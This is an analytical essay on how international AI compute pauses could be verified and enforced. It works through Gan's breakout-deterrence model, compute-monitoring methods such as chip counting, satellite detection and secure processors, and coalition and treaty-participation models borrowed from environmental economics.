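The calculations so far assume that a state learns of its partner's defection by the start of the next round. A breakout is secret, so the other side may learn of it much later or never. Monitoring protects a state only if it reveals the breakout within the response window, the period after a breakout starts when the state can still restore its position by responding. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much monitoring would be needed to deter a breakout and how much the parties would pay for it, and explains why an agreement that passes this test when it begins may fail it two years later.

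### What it takes to deter a breakout

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, imagines two countries, one about six months ahead of the other. They agree to pause research that makes AI more capable but continue safety research. At each scheduled review, each country decides whether to keep the pause or secretly break it.

The four payoffs are those of the repeated example in the previous section: *C* for mutual restraint, *T* for racing alone, *R* for a mutual race and *S* for restraint alone. Gan derives them from more basic guesses. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Control over advanced AI is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one breaks out successfully. The chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. A mutual pause is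 therefore worth *C* = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and an unanswered breakout is worth *T* = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. The same arithmetic gives *R* = 1.0 and *S* = 0.6.

Let *m* be the intensity of monitoring, meaning the average number of findings per month that a breakout would produce, and let *w* be the response window in months. If findings arrive at random but at a steady average rate, a breakout escapes notice for the whole window with probability *e*^(−*mw*), where *e* is about 2.718. A cheat that escapes notice gets *T*. If the other country finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and both get *R*. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

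*C* ≥ *R* + (*T* − *R*) × *e*^(−*mw*)

which is the same as

*m* ≥ *ξ*/*w*, where *ξ* = ln((*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*))

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and *ξ* (the Greek letter xi) measures how tempting a breakout is. With Gan's payoffs, *ξ* is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383.

The chance of finding the cheating in time then has to reach only 32 per cent. A country that cheats gains 0.7 if it succeeds (3.2 instead of 2.5) and loses 1.5 if the other country finds out in time (1.0 instead of 2.5), so it breaks even when the chance of being found out is 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5). With a window of 12 months, monitoring needs only about a 3 per cent chance of exposing the breakout each month, even though the average wait for a finding would be 31 months.

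Monitoring at this level discourages a breakout, but a government that attempts one anyway, perhaps because it values winning more than Gan assumes, succeeds 68 per cent of the time. Reducing that rate to 10 per cent would take six times as much monitoring.

The parties may refuse to pay for so much. Let *η* (eta) be the cost to each country of one unit of *m*, on the same scale as the payoffs. Each country pays *ηm* whether or not anyone cheats, and one that finds this too expensive can reject the agreement and take *R* from the race. Neither will therefore accept more monitoring than

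*m* = (*C* − *R*)/*η*

Gan sets *η* at 27, which gives a maximum detection rate of 0.056 per month. Deterrence at the start of the pause requires a rate of 0.032, so an agreement is possible. But even at the maximum rate, the chance of detecting a breakout within 12 months is only 49 per cent.

### Why the window shrinks

Gan assumes that the leader loses its strategic position when the follower overtakes it. The time the leader has to respond to a breakout is therefore the follower's catch-up time, minus any delay before the leader can restart. At the start of the pause this is 12 months, twice the follower's lag. The follower initially makes 81 per cent of its progress by absorbing the leader's methods. As the gap closes, it has less left to absorb and must close the last part through its own slower research.

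The pause stops capability research, but both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research capacity doubles every twelve because of diminishing returns. A follower that breaks out later starts from the same capability level but with more compute.

The effect is clearest for a country that relies only on its own research and would need 12 months to reach its goal if it started on the first day. If it starts a year later, it works twice as fast from the outset and needs 12 × log₂(1.5), or 7.0 months. If it starts after two years, it needs 12 × log₂(1.25), or 3.9 months. The window in Gan's main example shrinks more slowly because extra chips do not help the follower copy faster.

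| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Payoff after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.00 to each country. The monitoring needed to deter a breakout reaches the ceiling when the window falls to 6.89 months, at month 18.9. After that the agreement cannot hold in this example, even though the follower has not gained on the leader. At month 24 the two countries could still buy enough monitoring to deter a breakout, but they would be worse off than if they raced.

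This is a reason for a compute regime to limit chips as well as training runs. Gan's pause restricts how countries use their chips but lets the number of chips grow. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, the agreement would hold only until month 10.9. Gan does not work out the effect of freezing the number of chips. But the window shrinks in the model only because research capacity grows, so a cap on installed compute should slow the shrinking and might stop it, if better algorithms did not make up the difference.

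### What moves the date

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader expects 55 per cent of control from a race, not 50 | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind | never holds |
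| Equal countries, where a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Equal countries, where a 6-month lead is decisive | never holds |

Halving the cost of monitoring makes the agreement last for almost all of the 36-month pause that Gan considers. By month 31.8, too little of the pause remains for the follower to catch up before the leader would restart on schedule.

Under matched safety research, the follower commits to as much safety work as the leader, and inspectors check this too. Gan estimates that this would cut the risk of catastrophe under the agreement from 10 to 6.8 per cent. *C* rises from 2.5 to 2.6, which makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more worth paying for, so a window of 5.44 months is enough. The benefit remains as long as checking the safety work adds less than 27 per cent to the cost of monitoring.

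The results for similar rivals are the most worrying for the United States and China. A follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes 2.7 times as much monitoring. The two countries could not begin an agreement at the basic cost, but they could at half that cost, because a window of 3.45 months would then be enough.

If the two parties are also equal in capability, any secret progress puts the cheater ahead at once. There is then no catch-up time to measure, so Gan's answer depends entirely on how big a lead is assumed to be decisive, and nobody knows the right value.

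The dates in both tables are much less reliable than the direction of each effect. *Agreements Have a Clock* is a preprint by one author, who used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the code, and who reports checking all of the output. Gan acknowledges that the values of survival and control are not based on evidence. The figures for the follower's lag and catch-up time are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, an American research group. In the game, every finding is true and public, so no government has to decide whether an anomaly is a violation or an accounting error.

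The assumption about what makes a breakout decisive matters even more. In Gan's simulation, a follower that breaks out on the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the most advanced stage first, in month 39.6, after its scheduled restart. A breakout is therefore worth attempting only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a state could use it for coercion before the leader recovered. Gan also assumes that the follower would have 12 months to answer a breakout by the leader. If that window shrinks as well, the agreement may hold only until month 12.4.

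### A five-year pause

Gan offers the model as a test for Plan A, the verified pause that the AI Futures Project recommends, but does not predict, in *AI 2040*. In the plan, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, stop frontier development in 2035 with AI at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each country declares its compute. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited clusters and open their research to scrutiny. Each side's newest computers are also located where the other could reach them if the deal collapsed, which puts them at risk much like the chip deposits that Patell and Guest propose.

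Five years is more than three times as long as the agreement in Gan's example can last. The comparison is loose, because Gan's pause begins at an earlier stage, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering but not outdo the best scientists. Still, it suggests that Plan A would need cheap monitoring, a firm limit on new chips, or a much larger gain from cooperation than Gan assumes. Open research under the plan reassures a partner that nobody is hiding a breakthrough, but a follower that can read the leader's methods will probably catch up sooner. In Gan's simulation, halving the rate at which the follower absorbs those methods adds 2.9 months to its catch-up time.

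### A government that leaves openly

Monitoring can deter a government that weighs the gain from cheating against the chance of discovery, but not one that withdraws openly for domestic reasons. If a country leaves openly in Gan's game, its partner restarts at once and the departing country gets 1.0 when it could have had 2.5. A government that leaves anyway either has different payoffs or is not basing its decision on them.

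The leader's only protection if the follower withdraws is the response window, the time before the follower catches up. If the follower withdraws in month 24 and the leader takes two months to restart, the leader has about 3.7 months to spare. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, the window in month 24 is only 1.2 months, so the follower would catch up while the leader was still restarting.

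A government that is unsure about its partner's domestic politics therefore has reason to fund a fast restart before it funds more inspectors. A fast restart also helps against secret cheating. In Gan's example, cutting the restart time from two months to zero extends the agreement by eight months. But a government that keeps its teams and largest clusters ready to resume may look to its partner as if it is preparing a breakout. Slowing the growth of compute on both sides lengthens the window without giving that impression.

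### What inspectors learn

Gan counts only one drawback of monitoring, the resources it uses. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, regard the budget for inspectors as negligible next to the cost of an arms race. In their theory, the important drawback is the danger to the inspected state, which the previous section mentioned.

In one model of arms control, state B may arm in secret, and state A may respond with war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. B can stay closed, leaving A to rely on its own spies and satellites, or open itself to monitoring. Monitoring makes A more likely to detect any arming, but it may also help A in a conflict, because inspectors can recruit agents, find weaknesses and choose targets. A deal must therefore give A enough access to deter B from cheating, but not so much that A is tempted to use what it has learned against B. If no level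 of access achieves both, the two states make no deal, even though both would prefer one to an arms race.

Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three historical cases. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, the most successful limits covered only large warships, which governments could count through espionage. During the Cold War, most agreements covered arms that each superpower could monitor from outside. Three cases cannot show how often the trade-off decides the outcome, but their arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming in the past two centuries.

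Inspectors in an AI data centre might see military work, unreleased models or weak points in its security. If governments counted that exposure as part of *η*, the cost of monitoring in Gan's model, *η* could easily double, and at that level the model's agreement never holds. The risk of exposure could therefore prevent an agreement even if both sides could afford the monitoring.

The best reply for AI is that outsiders can see the largest data centres from above, as they could once count battleships. Governments can also choose checks that reveal little. A chip can report its approximate location without disclosing what it is computing. Inspectors can confirm, without reading any code, that the links between groups of chips are too slow for a large training run. A secure processor beside each chip could confirm that a run stayed below the limit without revealing the model. Aarne and Petrie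 expect such processors to ease the trade-off between verification and secrecy, but only if both sides trust the hardware.

How much exposure a state will accept also depends on how seriously it takes the danger. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) suggests that governments would accept a smaller verification burden for AI than for nuclear weapons because AI security was a low priority, though this might change as the risks became more pressing. Both governments now discuss AI at summits, but neither has offered to admit the other's inspectors.

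Uncertainty about a partner can make intrusive monitoring more acceptable. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that leadership changes and social unrest can make arms control possible. Adversaries that used to rely on informal understandings respond to the uncertainty by making lightly monitored agreements, while those that expected deception take a calculated risk by agreeing to intensive verification. The United States and China have both an unwritten understanding on military AI and strong mutual suspicion, so it is hard to say which kind of agreement they would choose.

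### What tests of the methods show

In Gan's example, deterrence needs monitoring that has about a 3 per cent chance of exposing a breakout each month. However, the tests researchers have run measure how much of the world's AI hardware outsiders can locate, not how quickly inspectors would find anything.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a count by the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch's researchers traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They attribute 1.1 million of the remaining chips to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. They also used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate the data centres that hold 15 per cent of the worldwide total, though they looked only for the largest sites.

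Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many more chips but still could not account for about a million. A run of 10^26 operations needs some 29,000 chips for 100 days, so a million is a large gap, even if those chips are scattered among many owners. Government declarations would narrow the gap, but inspectors would need an independent way to check them.

Satellite images work well for finding large data centres. In a test by Joshua Clymer, an automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every one below that size. Ten megawatts can power about 10,000 H100-class chips. A site of that size is recognisable because its large cooling equipment is unusual for such a small building, while a site a tenth as large uses the same kind of cooling as a hotel or a hospital. The 10-megawatt threshold comes from a single analysis with only four sites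 below it, and intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government could deliberately hide a site with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips.

Whether this is good enough depends on the size of training run the agreement prohibits. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set limits between 10^24 and 10^27 operations. At the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier, 10,000 chips would need three days to perform 10^24 operations, about ten months for 10^26 and eight years for 10^27. Satellites are therefore much more useful for enforcing a high limit than a low one.

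Detecting cheating also gets harder over time, because better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less compute. Governments would have to keep lowering the compute limit, and inspectors would have to find smaller sites. Gan does not model this effect. Tracking new chips from the factory would help, because inspectors would then have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins.

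Governments could at least ignore ordinary devices such as phones and home computers. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a defence of Plan A on the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that the largest successful training run spread across separate locations reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, and even that run used specialised AI chips. According to Plan A, training one frontier model on phones and home computers would take an estimated 5 to 10 per cent of all such devices in the world.

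Physical inspection of data centres is the method governments could use soonest. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judge that inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras immediately if the host country let them in. They think most of the technical alternatives need years of research first, and that physical access can often substitute for them. Inspection is therefore reliable in principle, but it may also reveal information that a rival could use against the host, which is Coe and Vaynman's concern.

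Checks on what chips are computing are less mature. Inspectors could rerun a sample of a developer's declared work and compare the results. This requires a data centre that both countries trust not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record all the data that enters and leaves a cluster, so that inspectors have raw evidence of its use. The method does not cover undeclared clusters, so it can confirm a declaration but cannot show that the declaration is complete.

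Location reporting relies on the speed of signals. If a chip answers a trusted server within a few thousandths of a second, it cannot be on another continent. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes the method as new to export enforcement and not invasive, but rates audits of cloud providers as relatively invasive. It also suggests using export controls to test methods that a treaty might need later. This would be a sensible way to measure false alarms and detection times, and the exporting country could begin without waiting for a treaty. Scher and Thiergart caution that today's chips probably need better protection against tampering before anyone could rely on what the chips report.

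Hardware-enabled guarantees are the most ambitious method. A secure processor attached to each AI chip would prove to outsiders what the chip had done, or stop it from doing certain things. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors take apart one in every thousand devices, chosen at random. If someone had corrupted 1,000 devices, the inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one. That is well above the 32 per cent that deters a breakout in Gan's example. But nobody has yet deployed these devices at scale, and the calculation assumes that inspectors would recognise a corrupted one.

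*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is more optimistic about timing. It concludes that countries could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort and installed purpose-built hardware. This may well be right, but like the other forecasts it rests on engineering judgement rather than a trial. No one can yet measure *m* or *η*.

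### Answering a violation

Coe and Vaynman treat strikes, sanctions and a matching build-up as equivalent because each is a costly way for one state to preserve its power against another. But as responses to cheating on an AI agreement, they differ greatly in how quickly they work and how much danger they add.

In Gan's model, the leader responds to cheating by resuming development, which requires no allies and no attack. But this threat is credible only if the leader would rather race than wait (*R* > *S*). That is true with Gan's chosen payoffs (1.0 against 0.6), but not with the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race from the start of the pause has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. A leader facing those odds would rather let the follower go ahead, however good the monitoring is. Gan finds that the threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months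 of further safety research. At the basic monitoring cost, the agreement can then hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

In the previous section's models, fear of a race can make a government willing to pause. But it also makes the government less willing to resume, and a partner who knows this has less to lose by cheating. If full-speed development by one country carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, the threat to restart is credible from the first day, but there is so little to gain from cooperation that the agreement lasts only 0.1 months at the same monitoring cost.

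Sanctions are slower. In Gan's simulation, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds only 1.3 months to its catch-up time, even if the restriction is in force from the beginning. Cutting off chips after cheating was found would delay the follower less, because it would keep the chips it already had. Sanctions can still deter cheating by making success less valuable. The temptation to cheat in Gan's example is 0.7, so a party that expected to lose more than that in trade would comply even if its cheating would be found only after the window had closed. The threat would be less of a deterrent to a government that expected its new AI systems to make up for the lost trade.

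Either response can also start late for political reasons. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank hostile to arms control agreements, argues that Washington "typically is loath to call out and seriously act upon opponents' non-compliance" and that officials come to value the process of arms control more than the results (NIPP 2026). The objection is still serious because there is so little time to respond. In Gan's example, one month of delay brings the end of the agreement forward from month 18.9 to month 14.8.

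Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a third response in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a state that saw a rival nearing dominance through AI would sabotage the project, by cyberattack or if necessary by force, and that expecting this would deter everyone from trying. They call this stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. Unlike a restart, sabotage delays the cheat without requiring the other side to join a race it considers suicidal, so the threat might be credible in the high-risk case where Gan's is not.

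Critics, including analysts at RAND, doubt that threatening to sabotage an AI project is comparable to nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack would be obvious, but a state threatening sabotage would have to judge a rival's progress inside a laboratory. It could misread the evidence, act too late or start a war. It also couldn't sabotage a project it hadn't located.

The threat of sabotage would be particularly damaging inside a compute agreement, because each side learns from declarations and inspections exactly where the other's most important computers are. If both sides plan to answer violations with sabotage, those records become lists of targets, and an honest government has good reason to refuse inspection. This is a severe form of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. Plan A tries to turn the same exposure into a safeguard by having both countries accept it in advance, but each must then believe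 that the other will attack only after a real violation.

### Verifying the rules or building them into chips

Aarne and Petrie compare two kinds of agreement that their secure processors could support. In one, the processors only report what the chips have done. In the other, the chips block prohibited computations, and changing the rules requires cryptographic approval from all or most of the parties.

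Restrictions built into chips may fail more dangerously than agreements based on verification. If one side breaks such an agreement and the other finds out, the victim can resume at once because its own chips are unrestricted. If the restrictions are in the hardware, the victim must first find a way to release its chips, while the cheat has already prepared to operate without the restrictions. In Gan's terms, this lengthens the restart delay. A cheat with a veto over rule changes could also refuse to release its rivals from the restrictions, leaving itself the only party free to race. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone could make an agreement based on hardware restrictions unacceptable to major powers.

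If an agreement relies only on verification, both sides keep large stocks of unrestricted chips, and they can turn all of them to prohibited work immediately if the agreement collapses. Restrictions built into the chips prevent that sudden race, because a government that wanted to leave would have to manufacture new chips without them, which takes time and gives the others warning.

On balance, Aarne and Petrie expect agreements based on verification to be more stable than those based on built-in rules, because a party that cheats can build only a small lead before the other side responds. They would favour built-in rules if breaking them for even a few hours could be decisive, but they consider this implausible at present.

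Their argument is strongest when the main worry is secret cheating. If the main doubt is whether the next government will stay in the agreement, built-in rules look better than their argument suggests, because a new president could not cancel them overnight. The choice would be hardest for near-equal rivals. With a window of about four months, they could not accept much delay in releasing their own chips, but an overnight withdrawal by the other side would also leave them very little time to recover.

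## Coalition models: whether others should go ahead without the doubtful party

When more than two states are involved, the willing ones can make an agreement without the doubtful one. Economists have studied this choice mostly through environmental treaties. In their models, going ahead is better if the remaining states still gain, or if they can penalise staying out. If the gain depends on the doubtful state, the others do better to make their promise of restraint conditional on its joining.

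### A coalition that nobody wants to leave

No court can force a sovereign state to join a treaty or stay in one, so Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, looked for agreements that states would keep because it was in their interest. The states that sign such an agreement form a stable coalition if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) calls these conditions internal and external stability.

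Suppose each of ten states can show restraint. A state that does so loses 3.5 but gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1, so a state that acts alone has a net loss of 2.5. If *k* states act together, each of them gets *k* − 3.5, so three states would lose 0.5 each and four would gain 0.5 each.

| States showing restraint | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider | Total for all ten |
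|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 26 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 32.5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | – | 65 |

Only the coalition of four is stable. If one of the four leaves, the other three stop, and the leaver gets 0 instead of 0.5. A fifth member would get 1.5, but it could get 4 by leaving, because the other four would carry on without it.

In this example, large coalitions form only when they achieve little. At a cost of 9.5, all ten states join and gain 0.5 each. At a cost of 1.5, each state would gain 8.5 if all ten joined, but the stable coalition has only two members.

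The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, has published a version of Barrett's model in which states choose how much to contribute and each extra unit costs more than the last. Three of ten states sign and achieve about 12 per cent of the possible gain. *Participation Games and international environmental agreements* (Karp and Simon, 2012) showed that such pessimistic results depend partly on the cost curves economists had chosen, and that stable coalitions can be much larger under other assumptions.

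### One doubtful member

The example can be extended to a doubtful member, though this extension is an illustration, not a published result. Three states are willing to join, and a fourth, which no other state can replace, will join with probability *q*. If the three bind themselves first, each gets 0.5 if the fourth joins and −0.5 if it does not. Each state's expected payoff is *q* − 0.5, so going first is better than having no agreement only when *q* is above 0.5. This threshold is lower when the three are closer to benefiting from an agreement without the fourth. It is 0.1 if restraint costs 3.1 and 0.9 if it costs 3.9.

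If the three states bind themselves first, they may also make the fourth less likely to join, because it then gets a payoff of 3 by staying out and only 0.5 by joining. Going first therefore works well when the fourth state wants to join but has a slow legislature, and badly when it is tempted to free-ride.

A minimum-participation clause removes this temptation by preventing an agreement from binding anyone until a stated set of states has joined. If the clause requires all four, the doubtful state gets 0.5 by joining and 0 by staying out. Each willing state gets 0.5 with probability *q* and otherwise loses nothing, so it can expect to gain from signing at any positive *q*, provided that signing doesn't itself lower its payoff.

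The drawback is that the doubtful state gains a veto. Its membership is worth 0.5 to each of the other three, so it could demand concessions worth up to 1.5 in total. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, had an entry rule of this kind. According to Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, after the United States refused to ratify the protocol, Canada and Japan insisted on generous credit for their forests and other carbon sinks before they would ratify it. Every signatory to a compute agreement could also go on buying chips while the agreement waited for its last member, and in Gan's model those purchases shorten the response window.

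A clause requiring all ten states looks better still, since each would then choose between 6.5 and 0. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* shows in theory that states voting on the threshold would pick the efficient number and that this coalition would form. But nine states could get 5.5 each by dropping the clause and going ahead, and a tenth that expected this could stay out and get 9. With a threshold of four, the threat to abandon the agreement is credible because three states would be worse off continuing. A higher threshold also makes it less likely that enough states will ratify. If each state has an independent 90 per cent chance of ratifying, four will all do so 66 per cent of the time and ten only 35 per cent.

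Making an offer conditional also doesn't help if the other state prefers no agreement. In 1992 the European Community offered to adopt a carbon and energy tax if other rich countries did the same. Barrett recounts that they refused and the Community dropped the tax. If Washington or Beijing would rather race than accept mutual restraint, it will likewise refuse a conditional offer from the rest of the world.

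### Treaty length as a threat

In Battaglini and Harstad's model (*Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, 2016), countries decide how much to pollute and how much to invest in clean technology. At most three countries join a treaty that fixes both, however patient they are, but many more may join one that fixes only emissions.

The reason is that countries invest little in clean technology when a treaty is about to expire, because a country with plenty of it can expect its partners to ask it for deeper cuts at the next negotiation. Economists call this a hold-up problem. If a country that everyone expected to join stays out, the others sign for one period only and wait for it to join. Meanwhile they all underinvest, which raises pollution and hurts the absent country too. To avoid this, it joins at the outset, and the full coalition signs a long treaty.

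The number of countries this threat can hold in a coalition depends on their patience and the cost of the technology. Harstad's formulas in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* allow up to 21 members if next period's payoffs count for 90 per cent of today's and the cost of clean technology rises as steeply as the cost of cutting consumption. If the technology's cost rises twice as steeply, the maximum is four. The members must also be free to choose the treaty's length after they know who has joined. If the length is fixed beforehand, the limit goes back to three.

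Eichner and Kollenbach, in *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, showed that the threat fails if countries have a cheap technology that they can build quickly, because they have no reason to underinvest in technology that pays off before the treaty ends. Solar plants take less than two years to build, while a large hydroelectric dam takes five to ten. Adding a quick technology with the same costs to the 21-member example reduces the maximum to four members.

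The argument applies poorly to compute. Chips and algorithms would be the hardest investments for an AI treaty to control, and they make racing easier, whereas clean technology makes restraint cheaper. A state that expects its treaty to expire soon has reason to buy more chips. Safety research and inspection equipment are closer to clean technology, but much safety research brings benefits quickly. The members in the model also wait because they are sure that the absent country will return. If it may have gone for good, they gain less from a short treaty and have more reason to sign a long one without it. The threat is therefore weakest against a state whose commitment is in real doubt.

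Political instability may increase the number of states that sign, even if it makes them less reliable afterwards. Harstad and Kessler (2024), in *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties*, consider politicians who want sustainable policies in future but are tempted to consume more while they hold office. A treaty lets them commit in advance, so more countries sign, especially where politics is unstable and polarised and cross-border effects are limited. The condition of limited cross-border effects hardly fits advanced AI. A signature also commits a successor only if leaving the treaty has serious drawbacks.

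Another way to attract doubtful states is to ask less of them. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* finds that broad, shallow and short-lived agreements can leave every country better off than narrow, deep and long-lived ones. A compute regime could start with data-centre declarations, which require little of states and become more useful as more states make them. A shallow limit on training runs would be less useful, because a limit high enough for every state to accept might not prevent any dangerous run.

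### Making outsiders pay

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) proposes penalising countries that stay out of a climate agreement. A club is a voluntary group whose members share the cost of something that benefits them all. It can last if every member gains, if members can exclude or penalise outsiders at little cost to themselves, and if no member wants to leave. Members of Nordhaus's club adopt a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members.

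He simulated the choices of 15 regions under 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. Without a tariff, no region joined the club. At a carbon price of $25 a ton, a tariff of 3 per cent or more achieved all the possible gains from cooperation. At $100 a ton, even a 10 per cent tariff left some regions outside, because cutting emissions cost them more than the penalty. In one example with a $25 price, the United States loses $8.2 billion a year by joining a club with no tariff and gains $44.1 billion by joining one with a 4 per cent tariff.

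A penalty becomes stronger as the club grows. In the ten-state example, a state that joins a coalition of four or more loses a net 2.5 from its own restraint. If each member could impose a loss of 0.7 on each outsider, four members would impose 2.8, and a fifth state would join, then all the rest. With a loss of only 0.5 per member, four members would impose 2, so the fifth state would stay out and the club would need six members before others followed.

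An AI club would have an advantage over a climate club because its members can withhold advanced chips from outsiders, while a climate club cannot withhold a stable climate. But two of Nordhaus's assumptions fit compute poorly. His tariffs slightly enrich the countries that impose them, whereas a supplier that withholds chips loses sales, so every supplier is tempted to keep selling. He also assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, but China could do so with export bans like the one on gallium and germanium, which it has suspended only until January.

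Barrett doubts that trade restrictions harsh enough to enforce a climate treaty would be credible or seem legitimate, but he describes a trade threat that worked on the United States. After the World Trade Organization ruled against American steel tariffs, the European Union prepared duties on politically sensitive goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a swing state. President George W. Bush lifted the tariffs in December 2003, before the duties began. Even the largest economy may therefore yield to a well-targeted penalty, though protecting steelmakers mattered much less to the US government than its lead in AI does now.

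### Paying the doubtful state to join

The willing states could also pay the doubtful one to join. Suppose that in the ten-state example restraint costs the doubtful state 5 and still costs each of the other three 3.5. The doubtful state would end up with −1 in a coalition of four, so without a payment it stays out. The other three would gain a total of 1.5 if it joined, so any payment between 1 and 1.5 makes all four better off.

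Nordhaus warns that payments can also break up a coalition. For example, three countries might share a gain of 300 equally until two of them realized they could take 110 each and leave the third with 80. No division is stable if a majority can always change it, so the club he proposes rules out side payments among members. The danger is smaller if one state is indispensable, because the others cannot form a majority without it. It would be greater if the members of a compute regime bargained over a separate chip quota for each country.

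A laggard in AI might need to offer the leader only a small concession to secure an agreement. With the values that Aarne and Petrie suggest, a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning expects 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from a race and 1 from an equal agreement, so a concession worth 0.08 would be enough. The laggard expects only 0.27 from a race, so it would still be much better off with the agreement after conceding that much. If winning were worth 4 instead of 1.5, the leader would need a concession of 1.88, but the laggard would rather race than give up more than 0.28. In general, concessions can produce an agreement only when the two sides together expect less from a race than from the agreement, which here means that winning must be worth less than about 2.2.

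These calculations assume that both sides agree on the odds and that the payment holds its value. A doubtful state should in any case receive its payment over time. Access to a shared computing cluster would suit this, because the other members could cut it off if the state left, whereas the state could keep any chips it had already received. Payment also encourages other states to express doubts, so the offer should be open to every state on published terms.

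### When one absent power defeats the purpose

In Barrett's model, each act of restraint does some good, and four states that show restraint achieve 40 per cent as much as ten. Whether this is true of compute depends on which danger the agreement is meant to reduce.

If the danger is that any project may cause an accident, a coalition can greatly reduce the risk even when one state stays out. If ten states each run a project with an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster that year is 18 per cent. If nine of them stop, it falls to 2 per cent.

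If the danger is that somebody builds superintelligence, one capable state outside the agreement may be enough to defeat it. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, thinks partial restraint may even make matters worse, because the most careful states slow down while the most reckless gain ground. Free-riding makes little sense here, since a capable state that left would destroy the benefit it hoped to enjoy without restraining itself. The states are therefore back in an assurance game. If success is worth 10 to each state and each gives up 3.5 by restraining itself, whatever happens, the willing states need to be at least 35 per cent confident that the doubtful one will stay committed.

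It also matters whether the state that stays out is ahead or behind in AI. If it leads, the others' restraint does nothing to slow the frontier. If it is a year behind, the others can pause for up to about a year before it catches up. That could be worth doing if they needed the time for specific safety work, but a one-year lead would not support a lasting limit.

A smaller coalition can still succeed if it controls something the absent state cannot do without. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that the few companies that dominate the chip supply chain are all in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Many steps depend on only one of them. By comparison, each of the nuclear goods that suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

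To keep an absent state from getting compute, the coalition has to stop it from buying chips, making them or renting them abroad. A single supplier without a substitute can close one of these routes, so the coalition does not need every company in the supply chain. But that supplier may have no influence over the other routes. ASML can refuse to sell lithography machines, for example, but that would not stop the state from renting a data centre in a third country.

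Chips that the absent state already owns are also a problem. Belfield argues that states cannot usefully stockpile them, because new generations make them obsolete within a few years. This is true during a race, when a state must keep up with the frontier, but old chips remain useful for much longer if the coalition freezes its own training runs. They can still complete the same training runs as before, and better algorithms would get more out of those runs each year. The MIRI team points out that chips wear out, but that may take years to make a difference.

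### Proposals for partial coalitions

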